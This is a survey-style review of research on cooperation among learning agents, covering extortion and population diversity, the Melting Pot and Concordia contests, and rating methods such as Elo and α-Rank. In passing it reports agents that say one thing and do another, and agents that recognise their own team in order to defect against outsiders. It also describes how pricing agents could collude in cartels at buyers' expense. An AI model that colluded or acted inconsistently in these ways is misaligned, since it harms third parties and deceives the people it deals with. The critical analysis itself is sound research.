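In the mixed pool, the fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, which leaves them open to influence from other learners. Partway through training, the agents began their games with each other by attempting extortion and then cooperated more, while they mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate. Every agent therefore learns quickly within a game and slowly shapes the other learners through its updates.

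The explanation fits PPI better than A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some fell back into defection, depending on the seed. The A2C extorter also played irregularly and earned about 1.25 per round from its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extorter. It may have learned a trick that worked against one particular network.

Both algorithms were also tested only with small networks of 128 hidden units, in one game with two players and two actions. Each match lasted exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues argue that networks this small play a match of this length as if it had no end, but a more capable agent might exploit the known final round. The learners also cooperated with partners from their own training run, which is weaker evidence than cooperation with learners from another run.

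### Why an agent's past selves may not be enough

Piche and colleagues also varied their language models' partners by including earlier versions of the same model, but models trained without the Advantage Alignment term still played greedily.

One possible reason is that an agent's past selves are less varied than random strategies. They all come from one training run, so once the agent starts to become greedy, more and more of its saved partners are greedy too. But the defection of the labelled agents and the results of another experiment suggest that variety is only part of the explanation.

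Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, first trained four agents to value their partner's reward to different degrees. Each learned from

own reward × cos θ + partner's reward × sin θ

with θ set to −15° (slightly competitive), 0° (selfish), 60° or 75° (both strongly prosocial). They then froze these four and trained a new, selfish agent against them, in grid-world versions of three games:

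| Game | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | What the new agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect | Mostly to match its partner |
| Chicken | Defect | Cooperate | Mostly to do the opposite |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | To always defect |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the four partners behaved differently, but none of them made its cooperation depend on the new agent's behaviour, so the best reply to all four is to defect. The payoffs may explain why the partners did not respond to the new agent's behaviour. At θ = 60°, an agent gives its own reward a weight of 0.5 and its partner's a weight of 0.87. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is then worth 4.1 against a cooperator and 4.3 against a defector, while defecting is worth only 2.5 and 1.4. Such an agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, while a selfish or competitive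 agent has no reason to cooperate in a single round.

A varied pool of partners can therefore still teach only one strategy. To learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs some partners that reward cooperation. A few random strategies do, but earlier versions of the agent reciprocate only if it had already learned to. This would also explain why earlier versions helped Piche and colleagues in one game once the alignment term was in place, since the agents then had some reciprocity to preserve.

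The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. The language models played 10 rounds instead of 100, which left less time to identify a partner and influence it, and they were trained with a different learning algorithm. Training the same language models against random fixed strategies would help separate these explanations.

Madhushani and colleagues also tested their agents with unfamiliar partners, including several versions of tit-for-tat. Training with the four varied partners instead of selfish ones raised the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.856 to 0.876 in the stag hunt. It lowered the score from 0.745 to 0.696 in Chicken and from 0.777 to 0.738 in the prisoner's dilemma. With three seeds, differences this small are weak evidence either way.

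Adding earlier versions of the selfish partners to training barely changed the prisoner's dilemma score (0.783). But it raised the score from 0.612 to 0.846 in a five-player game about eating mushrooms, some of which benefit the other players. So training with past versions can prepare an agent for strangers in some games, even if it doesn't teach the agent to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

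### Random encounters among selfish learners

Cooperation can also arise without any fixed strategies in the pool. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, studied populations of 50 agents. Each agent's strategy was again a set of probabilities that depended on the previous round, but the agent kept adjusting it by gradient ascent on its own reward. Depending on the condition, agents either kept the same partner throughout or were randomly re-paired after every update.

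Agents trained with random partners earned higher average rewards than fixed pairs in all four games tested, with results averaged over 10 seeds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, fixed pairs soon settled into defection. Randomly matched agents also moved towards defection at first but later cooperated. In a version where mutual defection damages the environment, fixed pairs cooperated about two-thirds of the time, while randomly matched agents reached full cooperation.

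Very small groups usually ended in defection, and consistent cooperation appeared only with about 10 or more agents. This is compatible with Weis and colleagues finding defection without fixed strategies, since each of their agents then had only one partner.

Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate even after the partner has defected. These strategies lose in the short term, but they give extortionate partners an incentive to become more cooperative. Two extortionate strategies pushed each other towards defection, the opposite of what happened between the PPI extorters.

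The type of learner may explain the difference. PPI agents adapt during a game as well as between games, so one can get the other to cooperate before either updates its parameters. Merrill and McAvoy's strategies change only between games. Merrill and McAvoy also use "extortionate" more loosely, for strategies that punish defectors but sometimes defect against cooperators.

More initial diversity was not always better. Populations did worst when most of the initial probabilities were very close to 0 or 1, because such strategies produce almost no gradient to learn from. But neural networks needed fairly extreme starting strategies, and often failed to sustain cooperation when the initial probabilities were uniformly random. Small changes to a network's weights could greatly alter its behaviour, so a single update could remove much of the initial diversity.

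Earlier studies had found that random encounters lead to defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that Q-learning, one-shot games or too little training may be responsible. One-shot games alone could explain the defection, because they give a player no second move with which to respond to a partner's first. Merrill and McAvoy measured success by the average reward within the population, which doesn't show how the agents would fare with outsiders. A newcomer that always defects could probably exploit the more forgiving agents.

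### Populations with mixed social preferences

Agents in a population can also have different goals. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a social value orientation, a target for dividing reward between itself and the rest of its group. At 0° the target is all the reward for the agent itself, at 45° it is an equal split, and at 90° it is all the reward for the others. The agent's penalty grows as the actual split moves further from the target.

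Each population had 30 agents, and every game brought together five of them at random. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. The table gives the group's total return and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything:

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
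|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When all the agents were pure altruists, most worked for the others while a few collected nearly all the apples. Populations whose orientations were high on average but varied somewhat shared the reward much more evenly. Across all the populations tested in HarvestPatch, the median agent's return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Clean Up, the corresponding returns were 14.4 and 4.2.

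Part of this advantage may come from the average orientation rather than from the mixing. The mixed populations had averages from 15° to 75°, while the uniform ones were at 0°, 45° or 90°. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where mixing made little difference to the totals. A uniform population at 75° would have been a better test.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues measured these agents' returns within their own training population. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) instead mixed agents from separately trained populations. Larger populations and mixed orientations tended to produce more varied behaviour, but training with varied partners improved performance in only some of the four games. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*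 (2023) compared training populations of one, three and five agents. Rewards in the test scenarios rose with population size in all four environments, by amounts that depended on the game and the scenario.

### The same partners, different lessons

Agents trained with the same partners can still behave very differently. In Pedersen and Crandall's experiments, some agents began with a separate phase of random exploration and others did not, but all met the same partners in the same order. The adaptability score was the lower of an agent's results with cooperative and uncooperative partners. Across three games, it averaged 0.418 with the exploration phase and 0.188 without it.

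One of the games was a stag hunt for three hunters on a grid. Of the 90 models trained with ordinary exploration, 41 always hunted the hare and 49 always hunted the stag, whoever their partners were. One group of these models averaged 0.47 with uncooperative partners and 0.58 with cooperative ones, but its adaptability was only 0.10 because each model did well with just one kind of partner.

The benefit of separate exploration extended to new partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents trained with three learning algorithms and then faced tit-for-tat, an unconditional defector and copies of themselves. In the stag hunt, however, separate exploration raised the adaptability score but lowered the average result with cooperative partners. The agents also never had to discover reciprocity, because one of their ready-made strategies punishes defectors. Pedersen and Crandall caution against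 extending the result to agents that choose individual moves.

### Seed agents

A single agent can also change how a group behaves when the other members receive no further training. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested this in the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Team members take turns arguing about what to do, then decide by majority vote. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, and placed this "seed agent" on a team with four unmodified copies.

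One seed raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, and a team of five seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time. When Hsing and colleagues let a single seed announce its choice but not argue for it, the rate fell to 38%, so part of the increase comes from the seed's vote, but most of it probably comes from its arguments.

The effect held with teammates that had not taken part in the seed's training. With one seed, cooperation rose from 62–70% to 90–94% among Llama models and from 36–46% to 52–79% among Mistral models, depending on the story told about the game. Some of the influence lasted after the seeds left. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with one seed, replacing it with an unmodified model reduced cooperation from 92.6% to 64.3%. But the remaining agents could still see earlier outcomes, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern without adopting the seed's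 reasoning.

Seeds had less influence when agents met in pairs. In a survival simulation where 100 agents trade sugar and spice, seeds traded well with unmodified agents, but trade among the unmodified agents improved clearly only when half the population were seeds. Late in the simulations with that share of seeds, 55.3% of encounters between unmodified agents ended in a trade, compared with 17.9% without seeds and 9.7% when a fifth of the population were seeds.

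Cooperating more can hurt a team. Hsing and colleagues selected training examples in which the agent cooperated whatever the other team did, and removed those that argued for retaliation. Because some rounds count several times over, a team that always cooperates against one that always defects loses 150 points in a game, twice what it would lose by defecting. Training can also teach a model to argue for defection, and in one seed such a model reduced cooperation among Llama models from 62% to 13%.

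## Benchmarks that test agents with unfamiliar partners

Joint policy correlation measures how well agents do with partners they didn't train with, but those partners learned the same game with the same algorithm and differ only in their random seed. An agent in traffic or in a market will also meet agents that somebody else designed. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know in advance whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to drive well either way. The paper's benchmark, Melting Pot, tests agents both when they are the minority in a group and when they are the majority.

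### How Melting Pot builds a test

Melting Pot separates an environment from the agents in it. The environment, called the substrate, consists of the map, the objects and the rules. The background population is a set of co-players that the testers supply. A substrate combined with a background population makes a test scenario, and the agents under evaluation are the focal population. A test has four steps:

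1. A developer trains a population of agents in the substrate, by any method and for as long as they like. The agents never meet the background population.
2. The testers fill some of the player slots with agents drawn at random from the developer's population, and the rest with background agents. Nobody learns during the test.
3. The players play a number of episodes, usually of 1,000 steps each.
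4. The testers average the returns of the focal agents, leaving out the background agents, and rescale the result.

Focal agents are the majority in resident mode, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, and the minority in visitor mode, where they have to adapt to habits they have never seen. A third test, universalization, fills every slot with copies of one focal agent to show what happens when everyone behaves the same way.

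The background agents, or bots, are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer decides how a bot should behave and rewards it for events that fit that behaviour, such as cleaning the river in Clean Up. Short programs can then switch a bot from one learned behaviour to another. Leibo and colleagues used this method to make a Clean Up bot that cleans only if other players are cleaning.

Suppose a developer has trained seven agents for Clean Up, and the testers place two of them among five bots that clean only after one of the agents starts. If both agents wait for somebody else to clean, the river stays dirty and hardly any apples grow. Agents whose training partners always did the cleaning may never have learned to go first.

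Say the two visitors collect 150 and 50 apples. Their average return is 100, however much the bots collect. If the worst reference agent earns 20 in this scenario and the best earns 180, the normalised score is (100 − 20)/(180 − 20) = 0.5.

### What the first baselines showed

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms in 21 substrates and tested them in more than 80 scenarios. For every substrate that was not zero-sum, they also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm, in which the players shared their rewards. They compared these agents with one that acted at random and with "exploiters" that trained directly on a test scenario.

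Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones overall. In the stag hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions with their training partners, but their test scores were closer to random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play, so neither kind of reward was a safe choice for an unknown scenario.

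The exploiters did not always get the highest score, even though they were trained on the test itself. In Clean Up and one version of Harvest, they failed because each maximised only its own reward. A normalised score of 1 is the best result among the agents tested, which can be far below the best possible result.

Universalization tests, in which copies of a single agent fill every slot, revealed a different weakness. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one algorithm's agents did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this test. Some of them had specialised in part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

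These baselines reveal little about variation between seeds, because Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per substrate. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, added games in which players have different roles, and used three training runs. Three runs are still few, given that Kopparapu and colleagues found three different outcomes among ten seeds of Hidden Agenda.

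### The Melting Pot contest

In 2023 the benchmark became a public competition, which Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Melting Pot Contest*. It used four substrates:

- Clean Up, with seven players;
- a prisoner's dilemma for eight players, who walk around a map, collect "cooperate" or "defect" items and then challenge one another;
- Allelopathic Harvest, where 16 players prefer different colours of berry, but berries ripen faster if everyone plants the same colour;
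- Territory: Rooms, where nine players claim walls for reward and can break into each other's rooms.

Teams developed their agents with 22 public scenarios, and 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of those teams beat the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0.

The final test was slightly easier than a fully held-out test would have been. During a ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could still adjust their agents, though they could not see the bots' code. Each team could also submit up to three final entries, and only its best counted.

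According to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the winner relied on hard-coded policies, written separately for each substrate, and used no learning. This was possible because the teams knew the four substrates in advance and only the co-players were new.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how such rules work. Marlshmallows, one of the top six teams, had its Clean Up agents line up along a wall. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water became cleaners and the others in the line only ate. Another team, monkey_king, had its agents count the teammates in the line. If there were three, one cleaned and two ate. The testers draw focal agents at random so that a developer cannot assign permanent roles, but copies of one program can still divide the work after the game begins.

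A team that did use learning, Tess-v1, found that self-play was not enough in Allelopathic Harvest. It rewarded its agents for planting red berries and for attacking anyone who planted another colour. Soon all the agents planted red, which left nobody to attack, and they unlearned attacking. The team then filled half the slots, and later three quarters, with agents that acted at random.

### Agents that recognise their own team

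Several teams looked for ways to tell their own agents from the testers' bots. In Territory: Rooms, Marlshmallows had its agents open with a fixed sequence of moves and treat any neighbour that did not perform it as an outsider. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else, but it trained unconditional cooperation because it found the two groups too hard to tell apart in the images the agents receive.

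A simplified calculation shows why recognition is tempting. Suppose eight players meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, for long enough that the first few meetings don't matter. Grim players cooperate until someone defects against them and then always defect. The average payoff of the focal agents is:

| Focal agents' policy | One among seven cooperators | One among seven grim players | Seven with one cooperator | Seven with one defector |
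|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.57 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Cooperate only with own team | 5 | 1 | 3.29 | 2.71 |

The testers' choice of scenarios affects which policy scores highest. If each scenario counts once, cooperating only with one's own team leads with an average of 3.00, followed by unconditional cooperation with 2.89 and constant defection with 2.14. But the contest's public set had three scenarios with grim players, which differed in how many defections the players tolerated. If the grim scenario counts three times, unconditional cooperation leads with 2.93, and cooperating only with one's own team falls to 2.33.

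Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns. In the first column, a visitor that defects gets the highest possible score while its co-players earn nothing from meeting it. Leibo and colleagues had proposed the background agents' average return as a secondary measure, which would show when this happens. In their tests, background agents generally earned more with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones.

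### Inferring abilities from scores

A single average also doesn't show why an agent did well. Tešić and colleagues analysed the contest with measurement layouts, statistical models that estimate an agent's abilities from its scores and from what each test demands. The organisers had labelled the 51 scenarios with 16 yes-or-no demands. Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicates and kept only demands associated with lower scores, which left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, being prosocial towards newcomers, coping with time pressure and being a visitor.

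For each entry, the model estimates an ability θⱼ for every demand j and one base rate ρ, all between 0 and 1. The predicted score for a scenario is a product of seven factors:

predicted score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

where λⱼ is θⱼ if the scenario has demand j, and ρ if it does not. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. The published estimates for two of the entries give roughly these predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

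| Entry | Base rate | Reciprocity | Prediction with no demands | Prediction with only reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Team 1 | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| From Team 5 | 0.803 | 0.705 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The Team 1 entry has the advantage in scenarios that require no prosocial ability but loses it in those that require reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern across the entries, where higher-scoring ones had higher base rates but some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocating, following conventions or dealing with newcomers. They think the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

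That is plausible, especially with a hard-coded winner, but the base rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, so most predictions include the base rate several times. An entry that does well overall tends to get a high base rate, whatever the reason for its success.

For most entries, the layouts predicted scores better than a baseline that always guesses the entry's average. Two standard machine-learning methods, XGBoost and tabPFN, were slightly more accurate but do not produce an ability profile. For several entries, none of the models predicted scores well, so Tešić and colleagues interpreted an entry's profile only if the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores.

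The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives figures for an earlier layout, which also used the substrates as features. Across the eight entries in its table, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.23 when guessing the average, 0.16 with the layout and 0.11 with XGBoost. (These are square roots of the mean squared errors, calculated from the individual rows because the printed averages do not match them.)

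Tešić and colleagues divided each entry's results into blocks of five episodes and set aside a fifth of the blocks for testing. Most of the test blocks must have come from scenarios that also appeared in the training data, so the accuracy shows how well the model predicts more episodes of familiar scenarios. A developer would want predictions for situations that nobody has tested yet, which would be harder to make.

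### Language-model agents in Concordia

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a similar contest for language-model agents, held in 2024. Concordia is a text-based simulation. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a game master, also based on a language model, decides what happens. The contest had five environments:

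- Reality Show: contestants talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the stag hunt.
- Pub Coordination: friends want to meet in the same pub but have different favourites, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- Haggling: fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- Labor Collective Action: workers choose between joining a strike and continuing to earn wages.
- State Formation: two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance, and each has to keep its own people's support.

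All 25 teams had to use Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations or guide the model through a series of questions. The final evaluation used 14 hidden scenarios that changed the time and place, the number of players and the co-players, again in resident and visitor modes.

In the general protocol, an agent's cooperation score depends on how many of the players cooperate with each other. The contest instead used each agent's own result as the score, because the environments were designed to reward individuals for cooperating. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

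Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In a strike, for example, workers need both skills, because they have to win over hesitant colleagues and respond to those who keep working. Some agents also lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another.

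The rankings depended on the co-players. The entry in2ai_megamind had the highest Elo rating (a rating based on results against other agents) after the hidden scenarios. In a final against four other leading entries and the baseline, it had the lowest rating of the six, while taehun_cgcal rose from fourth to first. Two teams had given their agents ways to detect copies of themselves, but these entries came 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline.

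These results come from 2024 agents built on a small model, so they are weak evidence of how today's much stronger models would do. Smith and colleagues also note that several participants' agents scored markedly higher in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones, a sign that the participants had fitted their agents to the public set.

However, more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites mixed results from newer work. In one study, models trained to reason became free riders in public goods games. In another, where agents could gain or lose a reputation, reasoning models responded more closely to incentives than ordinary chat models did. In a third, groups of more recent models produced worse outcomes for everyone when they put individual gain first. None of these studies repeated the Concordia contest,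 but they suggest that a new model could score either higher or lower in it.

### Whether the strangers are realistic

The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma shows how much the results depend on the testers' choice of co-players, and no choice is neutral. A car maker would want to test with the mix of drivers its cars will meet, but it doesn't know that mix, and the mix will change. Publishing results for each scenario helps, because developers can then weight the scenarios to match their situation. But this works only for the kinds of co-player that the testers thought to include.

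The bots may also differ from real co-players of the same kind. Leibo and colleagues checked each bot in 10 to 30 episodes to make sure it did what its designer intended, but this doesn't establish that it behaves like a human driver or a competitor's product. The bots also don't learn, so an unconditional cooperator in the contest keeps cooperating with a visitor that exploits it, whereas a person would soon stop. Tests with frozen bots can't show whether an agent would shape a learning partner over many games, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper did.

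The Concordia final partly addressed this problem by using the leading entries, which nobody had designed as test cases, as one another's co-players. But the entries were still unusually similar, because they all ran on the same model and pursued the same contest score.

A more basic limitation is that both contests mostly tested situations where cooperation is the right answer. Trivedi and colleagues chose scenarios where an agent can reach its own goals while promoting social welfare, and Smith and colleagues designed most of theirs so that agents gain by cooperating. Some scenarios in both contests included uncooperative co-players. These test whether an agent can protect itself, but not whether it would refuse a partner's offer that would harm someone else.

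Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms would look like excellent cooperators if only the sellers' profits counted. In Concordia's strike scenario, workers who hold together similarly gain at their boss's expense. An agent could need much the same skills to join other sellers in a cartel that raises prices. Measuring the background agents' returns would miss the harm to buyers unless the buyers were also players. To test for justified refusal, a benchmark would need scenarios in which cooperation harms a third party, and a score that counts that harm.

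### Training in mixed-motive games as well as testing

Downes and colleagues argue that researchers should use mixed-motive environments to train language-model agents, not just to evaluate them. A language model learns mainly by predicting text. The text describes people who cooperate or cheat, but the model gains or loses nothing by what they do. Downes and colleagues conclude that such a model can imitate cooperation with no interests of its own at stake, and expect its cooperation to be fragile when the model meets a new kind of defection.

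They propose comparing ordinary language models, models whose earlier results limit what they can do later in the same game, and models trained on the consequences of their own choices. They predict that only the last kind will show the variety found in human groups, which include conditional cooperators, free riders and people who punish others.

Their pilot experiment covers only the first two. It used 540 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro, in groups of four that drew supplies from a shared stock for eight periods. In one condition, each agent began with a reserve of 50, lost 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve ran out. To survive, it had to take an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 per period. Between 22% and 32% of the agents in this condition, depending on the model, took too little and dropped out. The surviving agents in every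 condition were asked afterwards what they would do at different levels of withdrawal by others, and none chose to take the maximum at every level.

But every agent received its full request even when the shared stock was too small to cover it, and an empty stock always partly refilled, so taking more harmed nobody and restraint helped nobody. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the environment contained no real dilemma and that the pilot does not test their main claim. The pilot does suggest that the models responded to the description of a scarce resource instead of the actual payoffs. A test that counted restraint as cooperation would have given these agents a good score.

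Other experiments show that training in mixed-motive games changes language models, though not always for the better. In the same games, Piche and colleagues' models became greedy under standard reinforcement learning and mostly cooperative with Advantage Alignment. Having something at stake is evidently not enough to produce cooperation, because the learning rule also matters. The training goal also has to suit the application. Downes and colleagues want agents that reproduce human behaviour in simulations, where a group without free riders is unrealistic. About 30% of people were free riders in the human experiments they cite, but a company that makes self-driving cars would not want that proportion in its fleet.

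If developers train in these environments, testers will have to keep producing co-players that no agent has trained with. MeltingTeam trained with bots from the public scenarios for a time, but found that they did not help significantly and left them out of its final entry.

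## Why scores and rankings depend on who else is in the pool

Suppose three policies meet in prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds with the usual payoffs. Each row shows what a policy earns in one game against each co-player:

| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always-defect** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

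In a pool where half the co-players cooperate unconditionally and half play tit-for-tat, always-defect averages 32 and tit-for-tat averages 30. If tit-for-tat's share rises to nine tenths, always-defect drops to 17.6 while tit-for-tat still earns 30. Always-defect scores higher only when unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the pool. The policies are the same in both pools, so an average score describes a policy only in combination with a particular pool. Something similar happened in the Concordia contest, where the entry with the highest rating after the hidden scenarios came last in a final among six agents.

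Researchers have developed rating methods meant to correct for the make-up of the pool. Each removes some distortions, but none produces a ranking that suits every purpose when motives are mixed.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo designed the most widely used rating system for chess. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each match, both ratings move in proportion to how far the result differed from the prediction.

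The Elo formula assumes that odds multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1, and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, then A's odds of beating C must be 9 to 1. Real results need not fit this pattern. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo can fail even in simple games where the players have a clear order of strength.

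Cycles are a bigger problem. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds for matches whose results are certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined a cycle among three Go programs, two versions of AlphaGo and Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

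Duplicate entrants also distort the ratings. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) points out that adding scissors players to a tournament gives a rock player a high rating. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example without a cycle, in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, the best-fitting ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because most matches now involve B.

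Elo also counts only wins, which is a disadvantage in mixed-motive games. Tit-for-tat never scores more than its co-player in a prisoner's dilemma, so it can't win a match. Always-defect outscores both of the other policies head to head, so it would top the Elo table in any mixture of the three, even where tit-for-tat earns far more points.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of duplicate agents. In a zero-sum game, two imaginary players each choose an agent, or a probability for each agent, and a player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that its choice beats the other's. The method finds the game's Nash equilibrium (the one that spreads probability most evenly, if there are several) and rates each agent by its expected payoff against that equilibrium.

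Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Each agent's average log-odds of winning are 0. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, which wrongly suggests that B is the best. Under Nash averaging, the two copies of C share the probability that the single copy had, and every agent still rates 0.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump when the results change only slightly. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues add that when the method compares agents across many tasks, the ratings may depend on just a few tasks and on which agents took part. They prefer voting methods, which treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Some of these methods also resist duplicates, but they count a narrow win as much as a large one.

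Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. If a tester applied it to wins in the prisoner's dilemma, it would put all its weight on always-defect. Using the actual scores brings back the problem of equilibrium selection, because among these three policies a pair of tit-for-tat players is in equilibrium, and so is a pair of defectors. Always-defect ranks last of the three against tit-for-tat, with a score of 14, but first against another defector, with a score of 10.

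### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, avoid choosing an equilibrium by using a model of evolution. The model has a population of m players for each role in the game, and everyone in a population starts with the same policy. Very rarely, one player switches to another policy at random. The others tend to copy whichever policy earns more, until the new one has either taken over or died out. It takes over with probability

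(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where Δ is the new policy's payoff minus the old one's, and α sets how strongly players favour higher payoffs. If both policies earn the same, the probability is 1/m. The method ranks policies by how much time the populations spend on them in the long run.

This method works for any number of players and any mix of motives, and it handles cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, a population spends a third of its time on each move. In the battle of the sexes, the two populations spend about half their time on each of the two agreements.

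The result can still depend heavily on who is in the pool. With the settings Omidshafiei and colleagues use in their illustrations (m = 50 and α = 0.1), the populations in the ten-round dilemma spend about 96% of their time in mutual defection and 3% in mutual tit-for-tat. Defectors can't invade a population that plays tit-for-tat. But unconditional cooperation earns as much as tit-for-tat there, so it can spread by chance, and defectors can then take over. Without unconditional cooperation in the pool, the populations spend almost all their time on tit-for-tat. Including unconditional cooperation, the lowest-ranked policy, therefore changes which of the other two ranks first.

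The shares also depend on the α setting. At α = 0.01, they are about 40% for mutual defection and 31% for mutual tit-for-tat. According to *α-Rank-Collections* (2022), users in practice look for the largest α at which a computer can still carry out the calculation, so the choice depends on numerical precision and not on how the agents learn.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, start from coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over joint actions. Here the actions are whole policies. A policy's rating is what player i would gain on average by always using it instead of following the distribution σ:

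rᵢ(aᵢ′) = Σ σ(a) [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)]

In equilibrium this gain is never above zero. The method chooses σ to minimize the largest gain, fixes the ratings of the policies with that gain, and repeats the process for the rest. The best policies have ratings closest to zero.

Duplicates don't affect these ratings, and Marris and colleagues describe the method as the first with this property for any number of players and any mix of motives. The ratings are also unique, and if one policy does at least as well as another against every combination of co-players, its rating is at least as high.

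Strong policies often tie. Four models from 2024 shared first place on LiveBench, a benchmark for language models with 18 tasks. Marris and colleagues consider this reasonable because each model was better than the others at certain tasks. In the ten-round dilemma, tit-for-tat and always-defect tie at −3.3, ahead of unconditional cooperation at −6.0, although the difference between the two matters a great deal to anyone who has to play with them.

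The ratings also don't reflect benefits that a co-player receives regardless of its own actions. Suppose each act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the other player gained 200 instead, every rating would stay the same and defection would still rank first.

### Distance from equilibrium

Another approach is to measure how far a group of policies is from a Nash equilibrium. NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

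NashConv = Σᵢ [max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]

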